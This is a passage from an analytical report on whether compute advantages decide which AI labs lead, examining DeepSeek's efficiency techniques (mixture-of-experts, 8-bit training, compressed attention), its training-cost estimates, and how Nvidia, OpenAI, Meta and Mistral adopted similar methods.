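In this model, the smaller developer, Lab B, has a higher loss than Lab A in every row of the table, and it would need a tenfold advantage in efficiency to draw level in the last row, just as in the first. Diminishing returns therefore can't reverse a ranking by themselves, but they can make it matter less. Something that improves B's results by a fixed amount, such as good data for a particular task, might be too small an advantage to put B ahead today but large enough once the gap has shrunk.

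### Performance ceilings

Beyond a certain point, a better model is no use for some tasks. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later progress hardly mattered. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings from practical ones. A model hits a technical ceiling when it has extracted everything its training data can teach it about a task, but the research they cite found this only in a simplified experiment. Practical ceilings are more common. An app that recognises a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rarer words.

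Once a leader reaches a ceiling, smaller developers can catch up, although the leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it harder for users to switch to an equally good rival.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker (2024) uses both arguments in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She says that when returns to raw compute are diminishing, advances in architecture and optimisation determine how much a developer gets from each unit of compute. Better data can also replace compute, because removing duplicates and poor examples shortens training without necessarily making the model worse.

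Hooker's evidence includes many small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to Falcon's 180 billion. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also finds that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters score below the best model under that size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

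These examples are much stronger evidence against absolute mapping than against relative ranking. Parameter count is a poor measure of training compute, which also depends on how much data a model processes. BLOOM appeared in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so Aya 23 benefited from two more years of progress. In some cases, the smaller model also came from the lab with more compute. Llama 3 and Gemma 27B both beat Falcon, but Meta and Google, which built them, have far more compute than the Abu Dhabi institute that built Falcon.

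Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledges that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but says that the frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". By 2026, that was too simple. Epoch AI notes that the best US and Chinese models don't always have the most training compute, and thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Hooker is right that compute alone doesn't determine performance, but a few inefficient models near the top don't show that a tenfold compute disadvantage is unimportant.

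### What a small difference in loss is worth

A small difference in loss often means a substantial difference in what models can do, which weakens the convergence argument. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. B's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and A's on 0.7%, the ratio that a tenfold compute lead would give if mistakes fell in proportion to the reducible part of loss. B's model then finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and A's finishes it 50% of the time. If both labs later cut their error rates to a tenth, the models finish 90% and 93% of the time, and the gap narrows to 3 points. But on a 1,000-step task, the improved models finish 37% and 50% of the time, so the gap is as wide as before.

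Someone who only needs 100-step tasks will soon stop caring which model they use, but someone who keeps moving to longer tasks will still prefer A's model. The calculation is idealised, since it treats mistakes as independent and real models can sometimes notice and fix their own. But it shows how new, harder tasks can preserve the gap between models even when scores on older tasks reach a ceiling.

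Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson came to accept this point. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, they and two colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually disappears even when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if some gap remains. Any metric with a maximum is meek, provided that more compute never lowers the score. A smoothly growing metric without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. In base 10, log log C rises by only 0.3 when compute grows from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

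Whether the gap between two labs shrinks or grows can depend on how one measures ability. The share of fixed tasks that a model completes can't exceed 100%, so the gap in that share shrinks as both labs approach the limit. The length of task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate q has no such limit. It is roughly −ln(q)/ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles it. Suppose that at 10²² FLOP, lab B in the table can do one-hour tasks and lab A can do 1.4-hour tasks. By the last row, B can do 8.5-hour tasks and A can do 12.2-hour tasks. The gap in task length has grown by a factor of 8.5, even though the gap in loss has shrunk by the same factor.

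In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power no longer matters to someone who just wants to beat a human. It can still matter when two programs play each other. Pilz and colleagues expect it to matter in other contests where people profit by outdoing a rival, such as algorithmic trading and lawsuits, because a slightly better model may win most of the rewards. They also note that some abilities, such as three-digit addition, appeared in language models quite suddenly after a small increase in compute. If a new ability appears that way, the largest developer has it alone for a while, even if its model's loss is only slightly lower than its rivals'.

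Convergence is therefore more likely on tasks with a fixed standard than at the frontier. Labs compete at the frontier by building models that do what no earlier model could, so the ranking there can still matter long after cheap models are good enough for most existing uses.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in data from 2025 and found some among cheap models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best score overall and the best score from models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed very quickly. But this comparison is based on the price of running a model, and a well-funded lab can sell a cheap model too. They had no estimates of training compute, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute, and the gap then looked constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive. The largest gap also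 came in 2023–24, while their model of training predicted a peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind the frontier on its Capabilities Index, and guessed that this was because the overall compute gap hadn't changed much either. This doesn't contradict the loss formula, even though the formula might lead one to expect the gap to narrow. The index combines many benchmarks into a scale without a maximum, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites work in which an index of this kind rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a constant compute ratio gives a constant gap, even while the gap in loss shrinks.

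Diminishing returns could also take a long time to show up. Even on a meek metric, the gap usually grows before it shrinks, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* warns that this growth may last for years. Epoch AI expects the US–China capability gap to stay roughly the same or widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build data centres that Chinese labs can't match. Leading labs can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small so far, but it could eventually widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

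## How mixture-of-experts and low-precision training save compute

Both sides of the dispute describe an efficiency gain with a single multiplier, but techniques save compute in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train partly because it combined two such techniques. A mixture-of-experts design produces a better model from the same number of operations, while low-precision training lets a chip perform the same number of operations faster. A rule that predicts capability from FLOP therefore becomes outdated when labs adopt mixture-of-experts designs, but not when they adopt low-precision training.

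### Mixture-of-experts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through every parameter. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters during training costs about 4 more. This gives the standard estimate of training compute,

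C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters each token uses and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model can't grow without costing more per token.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek describes layers with 256 "routed" experts, of which each token uses 8, and one "shared" expert that every token uses. A small component called the router makes the choice:

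1. The router holds a learned vector eᵢ for each routed expert. It multiplies this by the token's vector u and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1, sᵢ = sigmoid(u·eᵢ).
2. It keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and drops the other 248.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The eight experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by gᵢ, together with the output of the shared expert and the token's original vector.

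With this design, DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and their experts hold about 656 billion parameters in total. A token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters across all the layers. It also uses about 14 billion other parameters, mostly in attention.

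V3's training compute depends on the 37 billion parameters it uses per token, because skipped parameters require no operations. Other tokens use those parameters, and each expert learns from its own share of the data, so the model can hold much more than a dense model with the same compute per token. V3's efficiency multiplier is how many times more compute it would take to train an equally good dense model. That is probably less than 18, the ratio of V3's total parameters to those it uses per token, because a dense model with all 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3.

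Older designs such as Google's GShard had larger experts and no shared one. Smaller experts allow more combinations. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses 2, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and using 8 of the 64 takes the same compute per token but allows more than 4 billion combinations. The shared expert is meant to learn what nearly every token needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it separately.

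DeepSeek has kept this design and made it sparser. V2 used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters on each token, or 9%, and V3 used 5.5%. V4-Pro, released on April 24, 2026, uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or 3% (DeepSeek, 2026).

### Keeping the experts busy

A router can easily start to favour a few experts. If some do slightly better early in training, the router sends them more tokens, so they learn faster and the others hardly learn at all. An uneven load also wastes hardware. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips, so one chip with heavily used experts could leave the other 63 idle until it finished.

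The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective. But a strong penalty makes the model worse, because the router chooses experts partly to even out the load. In V3, the router instead adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score and picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, DeepSeek's method lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by 0.001. The weights gᵢ still come from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run but not how much each one contributes to the output. DeepSeek kept only a tiny penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

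DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters. The new method slightly improved its text prediction, from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte (lower is better), and raised its score on the coding test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In smaller experiments, a penalty based on the load across a whole batch of text worked just as well as the bias. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting individual passages use the experts unevenly, not from the bias itself.

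Mixture-of-experts also requires memory and communication that a count of operations leaves out. All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. In V3's training, this communication took about as much time as the computation. DeepSeek kept most of it from adding to the training time by moving one batch of data while computing on another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

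The larger V4 models were harder to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links sudden jumps in loss to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20% to training time while it is running, so DeepSeek turned it on only after a jump and turned it off later.

### Training in 8 bits

Labs commonly train in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. For V3, DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that in theory doubles their speed. Its version of FP8 has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and three for the digits. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only whole numbers, so 10.4 becomes 10. The largest number it can hold is 448, and the smallest above zero is about 0.002.

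This narrow range causes trouble when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Suppose most numbers in a table are around 0.005 but one is 4,480. Dividing the whole table by 10 makes the largest number fit, but the others shrink to around 0.0005 and round to zero, which erases nearly all the information in the table.

DeepSeek's solution was to scale small blocks of numbers separately, so that an extreme value affects only its own block. For activations, the numbers that pass between layers, a block is 128 numbers belonging to one token. For weights, the learned numbers in the matrices, a block is a 128-by-128 square. The shape of the blocks mattered. When DeepSeek used square blocks for the signals that pass backwards through the network during training, a model with 16 billion parameters failed to train properly.

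Rounding errors also build up when the products in a matrix multiplication are added together. Each number in the result is the sum of thousands of products, and the H800 chips that DeepSeek used keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they multiply in FP8. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2%. It therefore moved the partial sum to a different part of the chip after every 128 products and added it to a 32-bit total there. The same step applies each block's scaling factor, so the scaling adds little time.

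Some parts of the model stay in 16 or 32 bits because they are sensitive to rounding or use too little compute for 8 bits to save much. These are the attention calculation, the router, the normalisation steps, and the parts that turn tokens into vectors and back. The master copy of the weights also stays in 32 bits, and the system makes 8-bit copies of it for the multiplications. The next FP8 number after 1 is 1.125, so if the master copy were in FP8, a training step that should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001 would leave it at 1. In 32 bits, many such small changes can add up.

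DeepSeek checked the method by training two test models, one with about 16 billion parameters and one with about 230 billion, in both FP8 and BF16. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek says is within the normal randomness of training. It did not train V3 in both formats, so applying this figure to V3 is an extrapolation.

An error of 0.25% matters more than it seems to, because a large model's loss is already close to its floor. Under the scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use, a 0.25% higher loss at V3's scale is equivalent to having about 16% less compute. This is a worst case, since the measured error was smaller and may have been noise. Even so, 16% is much less than the gain from a large increase in speed.

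Training speeds up less than twofold because only some of the work is done in FP8. If the multiplications moved to FP8 took 80% of the run's time in 16 bits, doubling their speed makes the whole run about 1.7 times as fast. FP8 numbers also use less memory and take less time to send between chips.

### Compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek's changes to attention mainly save memory and make models cheaper to run. When a model generates text, it compares each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing those tokens each time, it keeps a KV cache, which holds two vectors per token, a key and a value, for each attention head (one of several attention calculations run in parallel). With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

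Instead of storing full keys and values, multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position, and rebuilds the keys and values from the vector. This makes the cache 57 times smaller, reducing it from about 400 gigabytes to 7 for a document of 100,000 tokens in 16 bits. A company can then serve many more users per chip, but training doesn't require many fewer operations. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) puts the training multiplier of multi-query attention, a simpler way to shrink the cache, at 1x, meaning no saving.

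Sparse attention cuts operations too. In V3.2, DeepSeek introduced a small "indexer" that uses little compute to score the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation runs only on the highest-scoring ones. V4 alternates between two versions of sparse attention. In one, the model merges every 4 tokens into one entry and picks the most relevant entries (1,024 in V4-Pro). In the other, it merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the entries. With a million tokens, the first version chooses from 250,000 entries and the second uses about 7,800. Both also attend to the last 128 tokens without merging them.

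As a result, V4-Pro uses only 27% as many operations as V3.2 to produce a token at that length, and 10% of the cache, even though it has more active parameters. The saving is much smaller on short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation. Training on long texts also takes less compute. DeepSeek used ordinary attention for only the first 1 trillion of V4-Flash's 32 trillion training tokens, then switched to sparse attention at a length of 64,000 tokens for the rest. It made the same switch for V4-Pro after a longer first stage. Reinforcement learning also takes less compute, because it involves generating a great many long answers.

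### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the standard estimate for V3 is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

This compute estimate covers only pre-training and is slightly low because it omits the comparisons between tokens in attention. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

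Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. With about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the same formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times as much as V3. According to Josephson, training took about 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many as V3 needed.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (64.4 to 52.8) and the mathematics test MATH (61.6 to 49.0). But Llama was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a standard collection, at 0.542 bits per byte to V3's 0.548. V3's efficiency advantage is therefore less than 11.5x on that measure, though it could be more on mathematics. Whatever its size, the advantage doesn't come from mixture-of-experts alone, because V3 also had different training data, which DeepSeek had enriched with mathematics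 and code, and learned to predict two tokens ahead instead of one.

V3's and Llama's chips each averaged about 340 trillion operations per second in pre-training, calculated by dividing total operations by chip-hours. Meta trained Llama in 16 bits, so FP8 should have made V3's chips much faster. They probably lost about as much time to communication as they gained from FP8, because mixture-of-experts needs a lot of communication and the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has slower links between chips. On these rough figures, almost the whole saving in chip-hours came from doing fewer operations, although V3 would have taken longer without FP8.

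The same formula gives estimates for DeepSeek's later models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
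| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3. Its base model beats that of V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, though it does worse on some coding and mathematics. V4.1-Flash took less than half the compute of V4-Pro. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the V4.1-Flash base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and partly credits better data. The compute total for V4.1-Flash leaves out 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, which take very few operations to use. All these models are mixtures of experts, so the design alone can't explain the progress from one to the next. The comparisons are also DeepSeek's own, and it has an interest in showing that its new models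 are efficient.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The company says this figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data.

The V3 technical report describes experiments that compare 8-bit with 16-bit training, the two ways of balancing experts, and training with and without the prediction of an extra token. If each was a separate run, together they took about 6×10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute used to pre-train V3. That total includes only the experiments DeepSeek published. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $60 million.

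The figure also leaves out salaries, and probably the cost of the R1 model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. It counts rent for the chips rather than their purchase price, which is reasonable for a two-month project. At the roughly $20,000 per chip implied by Amodei's figures, the 2,048 H800s cost about $40 million to buy. A group with only $5.6 million could have repeated the final run if it could rent the cluster and already knew exactly what to do.

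V3's $5.6 million is still a valid figure for the cost of one successful run, and it is useful when compared with the cost of other successful runs. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million. Comparing V3's figure with another company's whole research budget makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

### Capability per operation and operations per chip-hour

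The number of operations in a training run is the number of chip-hours, H, times the operations that a chip completes per hour, r. Effective compute is then

M·C = M·r·H

where M is the efficiency multiplier and C is training compute, as before. Mixture-of-experts raises M, because each operation contributes more to the model's capability. Low-precision training raises r.

Suppose some level of capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach with old methods, on chips that run at the same rate as V3's and cost $2 an hour. The table shows the effect of a design that multiplies M by 4 and a number format that multiplies r by 1.5. Both multipliers are invented for illustration.

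| Methods | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.2 million | $16 million |
| Better design (M × 4) | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 million | $4 million |
| Lower precision (r × 1.5) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.4 million | $11 million |
| Both | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 million | $3 million |

The better design changes every column. A law that applies to models above 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer cover a model of this capability, and an estimate in chips or dollars would also be wrong. Lower precision changes only the last two columns. The law would still cover the model, but a government that limited a rival's chips to keep it below this capability would have set the limit too high.

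The division isn't exact. Rounding errors may lower M a little, and communication between experts lowers r, as the comparison with Llama suggests. The unit of measurement can also make the two harder to separate. In its charts of the compute needed to run a model, DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. In that unit, lower precision appears to reduce the number of operations even when the model performs just as many. A FLOP threshold normally counts operations equally, whatever their precision.

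The difference also affects comparisons between labs. Counting fleets in H100-equivalents assumes that every lab gets the same number of operations out of each chip. If a lab has a tenth of its rival's chips but trains in 8 bits while the rival trains in 16, its r might be 1.5 times as high, and the gap in operations would be less than 7 to 1. That advantage disappears once the rival switches to 8 bits too.

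## Whether better-resourced labs adopted these techniques

Compute will keep predicting which labs lead only if labs with many chips adopt efficient methods reasonably soon. In early 2025, people could only predict that they would. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, for example, argued that competitors can build on advances a developer shares publicly, but gave no example of a large lab doing so. By October 2026 there was almost two years of evidence, though most of it comes from companies that publish their designs, and the leading labs mostly don't.

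The best evidence of adoption is a technical report in which a better-resourced lab uses a technique and cites a constrained lab for it. A similar design without a citation is weaker evidence, because the lab may have thought of it independently or taken it from someone else. Press reports are weaker still when they rest on unnamed sources.

### Where the techniques came from

Much of what made DeepSeek-V3 cheap came from other labs. Google researchers introduced mixture-of-experts layers for language models in 2017 and developed them further in GShard (2020) and GLaM (2022). Mistral AI released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023 and xAI released one in March 2024, each with eight large experts per layer. DeepSeek's contribution, published in January 2024, was to use many small experts alongside shared ones. That August, it added its method for balancing the load across experts.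 Amodei said DeepSeek had pushed mixture-of-experts further than anyone had before, which seems about right.

Low-precision training has a similar history. Barnett's catalogue in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* traces V3's 8-bit methods to earlier papers, including one by the British chip maker Graphcore (June 2022) and one by Microsoft (October 2023). In September 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published a standard in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. DeepSeek used the same basic idea in V3 fifteen months later and added a working recipe for a very large model, with enough detail for others to follow.

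Researchers at Meta published multi-token prediction in April 2024, and DeepSeek published its own version eight months later. Multi-head latent attention, from May 2024, is more plausibly a DeepSeek invention, as is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek introduced in February 2024. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. If one of four answers is correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25, before rescaling. Older methods usually trained a second large network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

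Another case is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns training signals into changes to a model's parameters). Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, and several collaborators published it in 2024, and Moonshot AI showed in 2025 that it worked for larger language models.

| Technique | Origin | What a constrained lab added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Google, 2017 | DeepSeek: many small experts, shared experts, a new way to balance the load |
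| 8-bit training | Chip makers and Microsoft, 2022–23 | DeepSeek: a published recipe for a very large model |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek: its own version, used in V3 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | The invention itself |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | The invention itself |
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators, 2024 | Moonshot AI: use in larger language models |

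Barnett attributes 5 of the 17 innovations he found in V3 to DeepSeek. He thinks even this share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. A rival that adopts a design like V3's may therefore be taking most of it from the same Google, Meta and Microsoft papers that DeepSeek read.

### Nvidia's cited borrowing

Nvidia provides the clearest record of borrowing, because it publishes detailed reports on its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) credits Google's 2017 paper for mixture-of-experts in general and DeepSeek's January 2024 paper for the small and shared experts. The model has 128 routed experts per layer and uses 6 of them for each token, plus 2 shared ones, so only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters are active at a time.

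In a paper on the Nemotron 3 family, Nvidia (2025) credits multi-token prediction to Meta's researchers and DeepSeek. When Nvidia tested the technique on a model with 8 billion active parameters, scores rose by about 2.4% on average across benchmarks, including from 45.1 to 47.8 on MMLU-Pro. Nvidia also used GRPO to train the Nemotron 3 models, citing DeepSeek's 2024 paper.

Nvidia used multi-token prediction in a larger released model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The extra predictions also speed up text generation, because the model can draft several tokens and then check them all at once. Nvidia changed the design so that the same component could draft tokens at any distance ahead. When each model drafted seven tokens at a time, Super averaged 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1. *Nemotron 3 Super* also cites DeepSeek's paper on balancing experts, although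 a citation alone doesn't show that Nvidia used the method. Nvidia kept multi-token prediction in its next generation, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

Nvidia also improved on DeepSeek's small experts. Its LatentMoE design compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts. Compressing it from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, for instance, cuts both the traffic between chips and the memory each expert needs by three quarters. Nvidia used the saving to fit about four times as many experts: 512 per layer with 22 active, instead of 128 with 6 active. In models of almost identical size, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, LatentMoE raised the MMLU-Pro score from 48.3 to 52.9 and the average coding score from 52.0 to 55.1. A lab that adopts a rival's technique can therefore end up with a better version of it, although DeepSeek can also adopt the improvements Nvidia publishes.

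Nvidia developed its own low-precision training recipe, which uses 4 bits where DeepSeek's used 8. It published the recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) and then used 4-bit training for Super. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens with most of its layers in 4 bits. To measure the effect on quality, Nvidia took copies of Ultra at three points in training and continued training each in 16 bits for a while. The 4-bit version's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average.

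Muon may be the next technique to spread. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares it with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, on two Nemotron-style designs. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size (the amount of text processed between updates) and kept improving as the batches grew, while AdamW did not. The runs used up to about 5×10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train Ultra, so they are a serious test but do not yet amount to adoption in a major release.

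Nvidia has plenty of chips, and its reports show that it read DeepSeek's papers closely and used what it found. But Nvidia isn't one of the labs competing to have the most capable model. By the standard formula, Ultra's pre-training took about 6.6×10²⁴ FLOP, twice V3's total and about a sixth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two years earlier. Nvidia also earns its money by selling chips to other developers, so it has a reason to publish recipes that a frontier lab would keep to itself.

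### OpenAI's open models

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger one as a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion (4.4%) are active for each token. This makes it slightly sparser than DeepSeek-V3. The card cites Google's papers for the design, and none of its 35 references is to DeepSeek.

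The two designs differ in their details. OpenAI's model has 128 experts per layer and uses 4, and the card describes no shared expert. V3's experts are also much narrower relative to the rest of the model. Each has an inner width of 2,048, compared with a vector length of 7,168, whereas OpenAI's parameter counts imply an inner width about equal to its model's vector length of 2,880. OpenAI stores the expert weights in the Open Compute Project's format, at roughly 4 bits each, but it introduced this format in post-training to make the model fit on one chip. The card doesn't describe any use of low precision in pre-training.

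OpenAI didn't adopt multi-head latent attention either. It used grouped-query attention, a Google method from May 2023 in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. With 8 keys and 8 values of 64 numbers each, the model stores 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 576 in V3. Nvidia took the same method further in Super and Ultra, which store only 512 numbers per token in each of the few layers that use attention. These labs already had a good way to shrink the cache a year before DeepSeek published its own, so they had less to gain from switching.

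The card does show OpenAI borrowing from groups with far less compute. The company uses rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, and cites the paper that introduced them. Barnett lists that paper as the work of a Chinese company in February 2021, with experiments that used only about 10²⁰ FLOP. Google had used the method in its PaLM model by April 2022, 14 months later. OpenAI also used FlashAttention, which came from academics, and YaRN, a method for handling longer texts from a small group of open-source and university researchers. These cases support the general premise better than the search for DeepSeek citations does, because they show that some of the richest labs adopt techniques from much poorer ones.

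### Meta and Mistral AI

On an earnings call in January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to use in its own systems. The Information reported the same month that Meta had set up teams to study how DeepSeek kept its costs down.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, its first family of mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts layers in one of them, Maverick, have 128 routed experts and one shared expert, which resembles DeepSeek's design. But each token uses only one routed expert, as in some of Google's older models. Llama 4 came out little more than three months after DeepSeek-V3, about as long as a single large training run takes, so Meta had probably decided on a mixture of experts before it saw V3. It could still have taken the shared expert from DeepSeek's earlier papers.

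Mistral AI's flagship looks much more like V3. The company's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes a "granular" mixture of experts with 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, compared with V3's 37 billion out of 671 billion. Nvidia also uses "granular" to describe DeepSeek's small experts. Mistral AI's earlier models had used a few large experts, so the company had changed its approach. The next version, described in the company's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), has a listed date of November 5, 2026. It keeps the granular design, with 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion.

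These product pages are short and have no references, so a missing citation is very weak evidence against borrowing. The close match in size makes borrowing likely. But The Decoder reports that Mistral AI trained Large 3 on about 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, only about one and a half times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. If Mistral AI did borrow the design, it passed between two labs with modest budgets. That fits the forecast in the CSIS commentary that smaller companies and start-ups would reproduce DeepSeek's methods.

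### What silence from closed labs shows

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI rarely publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders have little evidence about which techniques they use. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called DeepSeek V3's handling of the key-value cache and its use of mixture-of-experts particularly innovative. Because he knows Anthropic's methods, his praise is a hint that DeepSeek had done something new. But he left open whether US labs had already discovered the same things, and he didn't say whether Anthropic would use them.

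A closed lab's silence is only weak evidence that it didn't borrow from DeepSeek. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the lab borrowed, and that a lab that borrowed would reveal it 5% of the time. If the lab reveals nothing, the probability that it borrowed falls to about 49%. DeepSeek's absence from OpenAI's reference list is stronger evidence, because OpenAI cited other outside work there. If OpenAI would have cited a borrowed technique half the time, the probability that it borrowed falls from 50% to 33%.

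Even that applies only to OpenAI's open models. The company may use different designs in its flagship products, and it has a commercial reason to leave its best methods out of a model that anyone can download.

### Techniques that depend on the hardware

Some of DeepSeek's work would be of little use to a lab with better chips. For example, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication to cope with the chip's slow links.

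As a rough illustration, suppose a batch takes 1 second to compute and 1 second to communicate, or 2 seconds if the chip does them one after the other. Setting aside 20 of the chip's 132 units for communication slows computation to 132/112, or about 1.18 seconds, but communication happens at the same time, so training is about 1.7 times as fast. On a cluster where communication takes only 0.1 seconds, the ordinary method takes 1.1 seconds and DeepSeek's still takes 1.18, which makes training about 7% slower. The scheme speeds up training only if communication takes more than about 18% as long as computation.

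Real systems have more options than this. For example, a lab with faster links could set aside fewer units. Better chips also don't remove the problem altogether, because the H800's links are slower only within a machine, and V3's experts were spread over many machines. Nvidia identifies traffic between experts as the main bottleneck when a company serves many users at once, even on unrestricted hardware. It designed LatentMoE partly to reduce that traffic, whereas DeepSeek dealt with a similar problem by hiding the delay.

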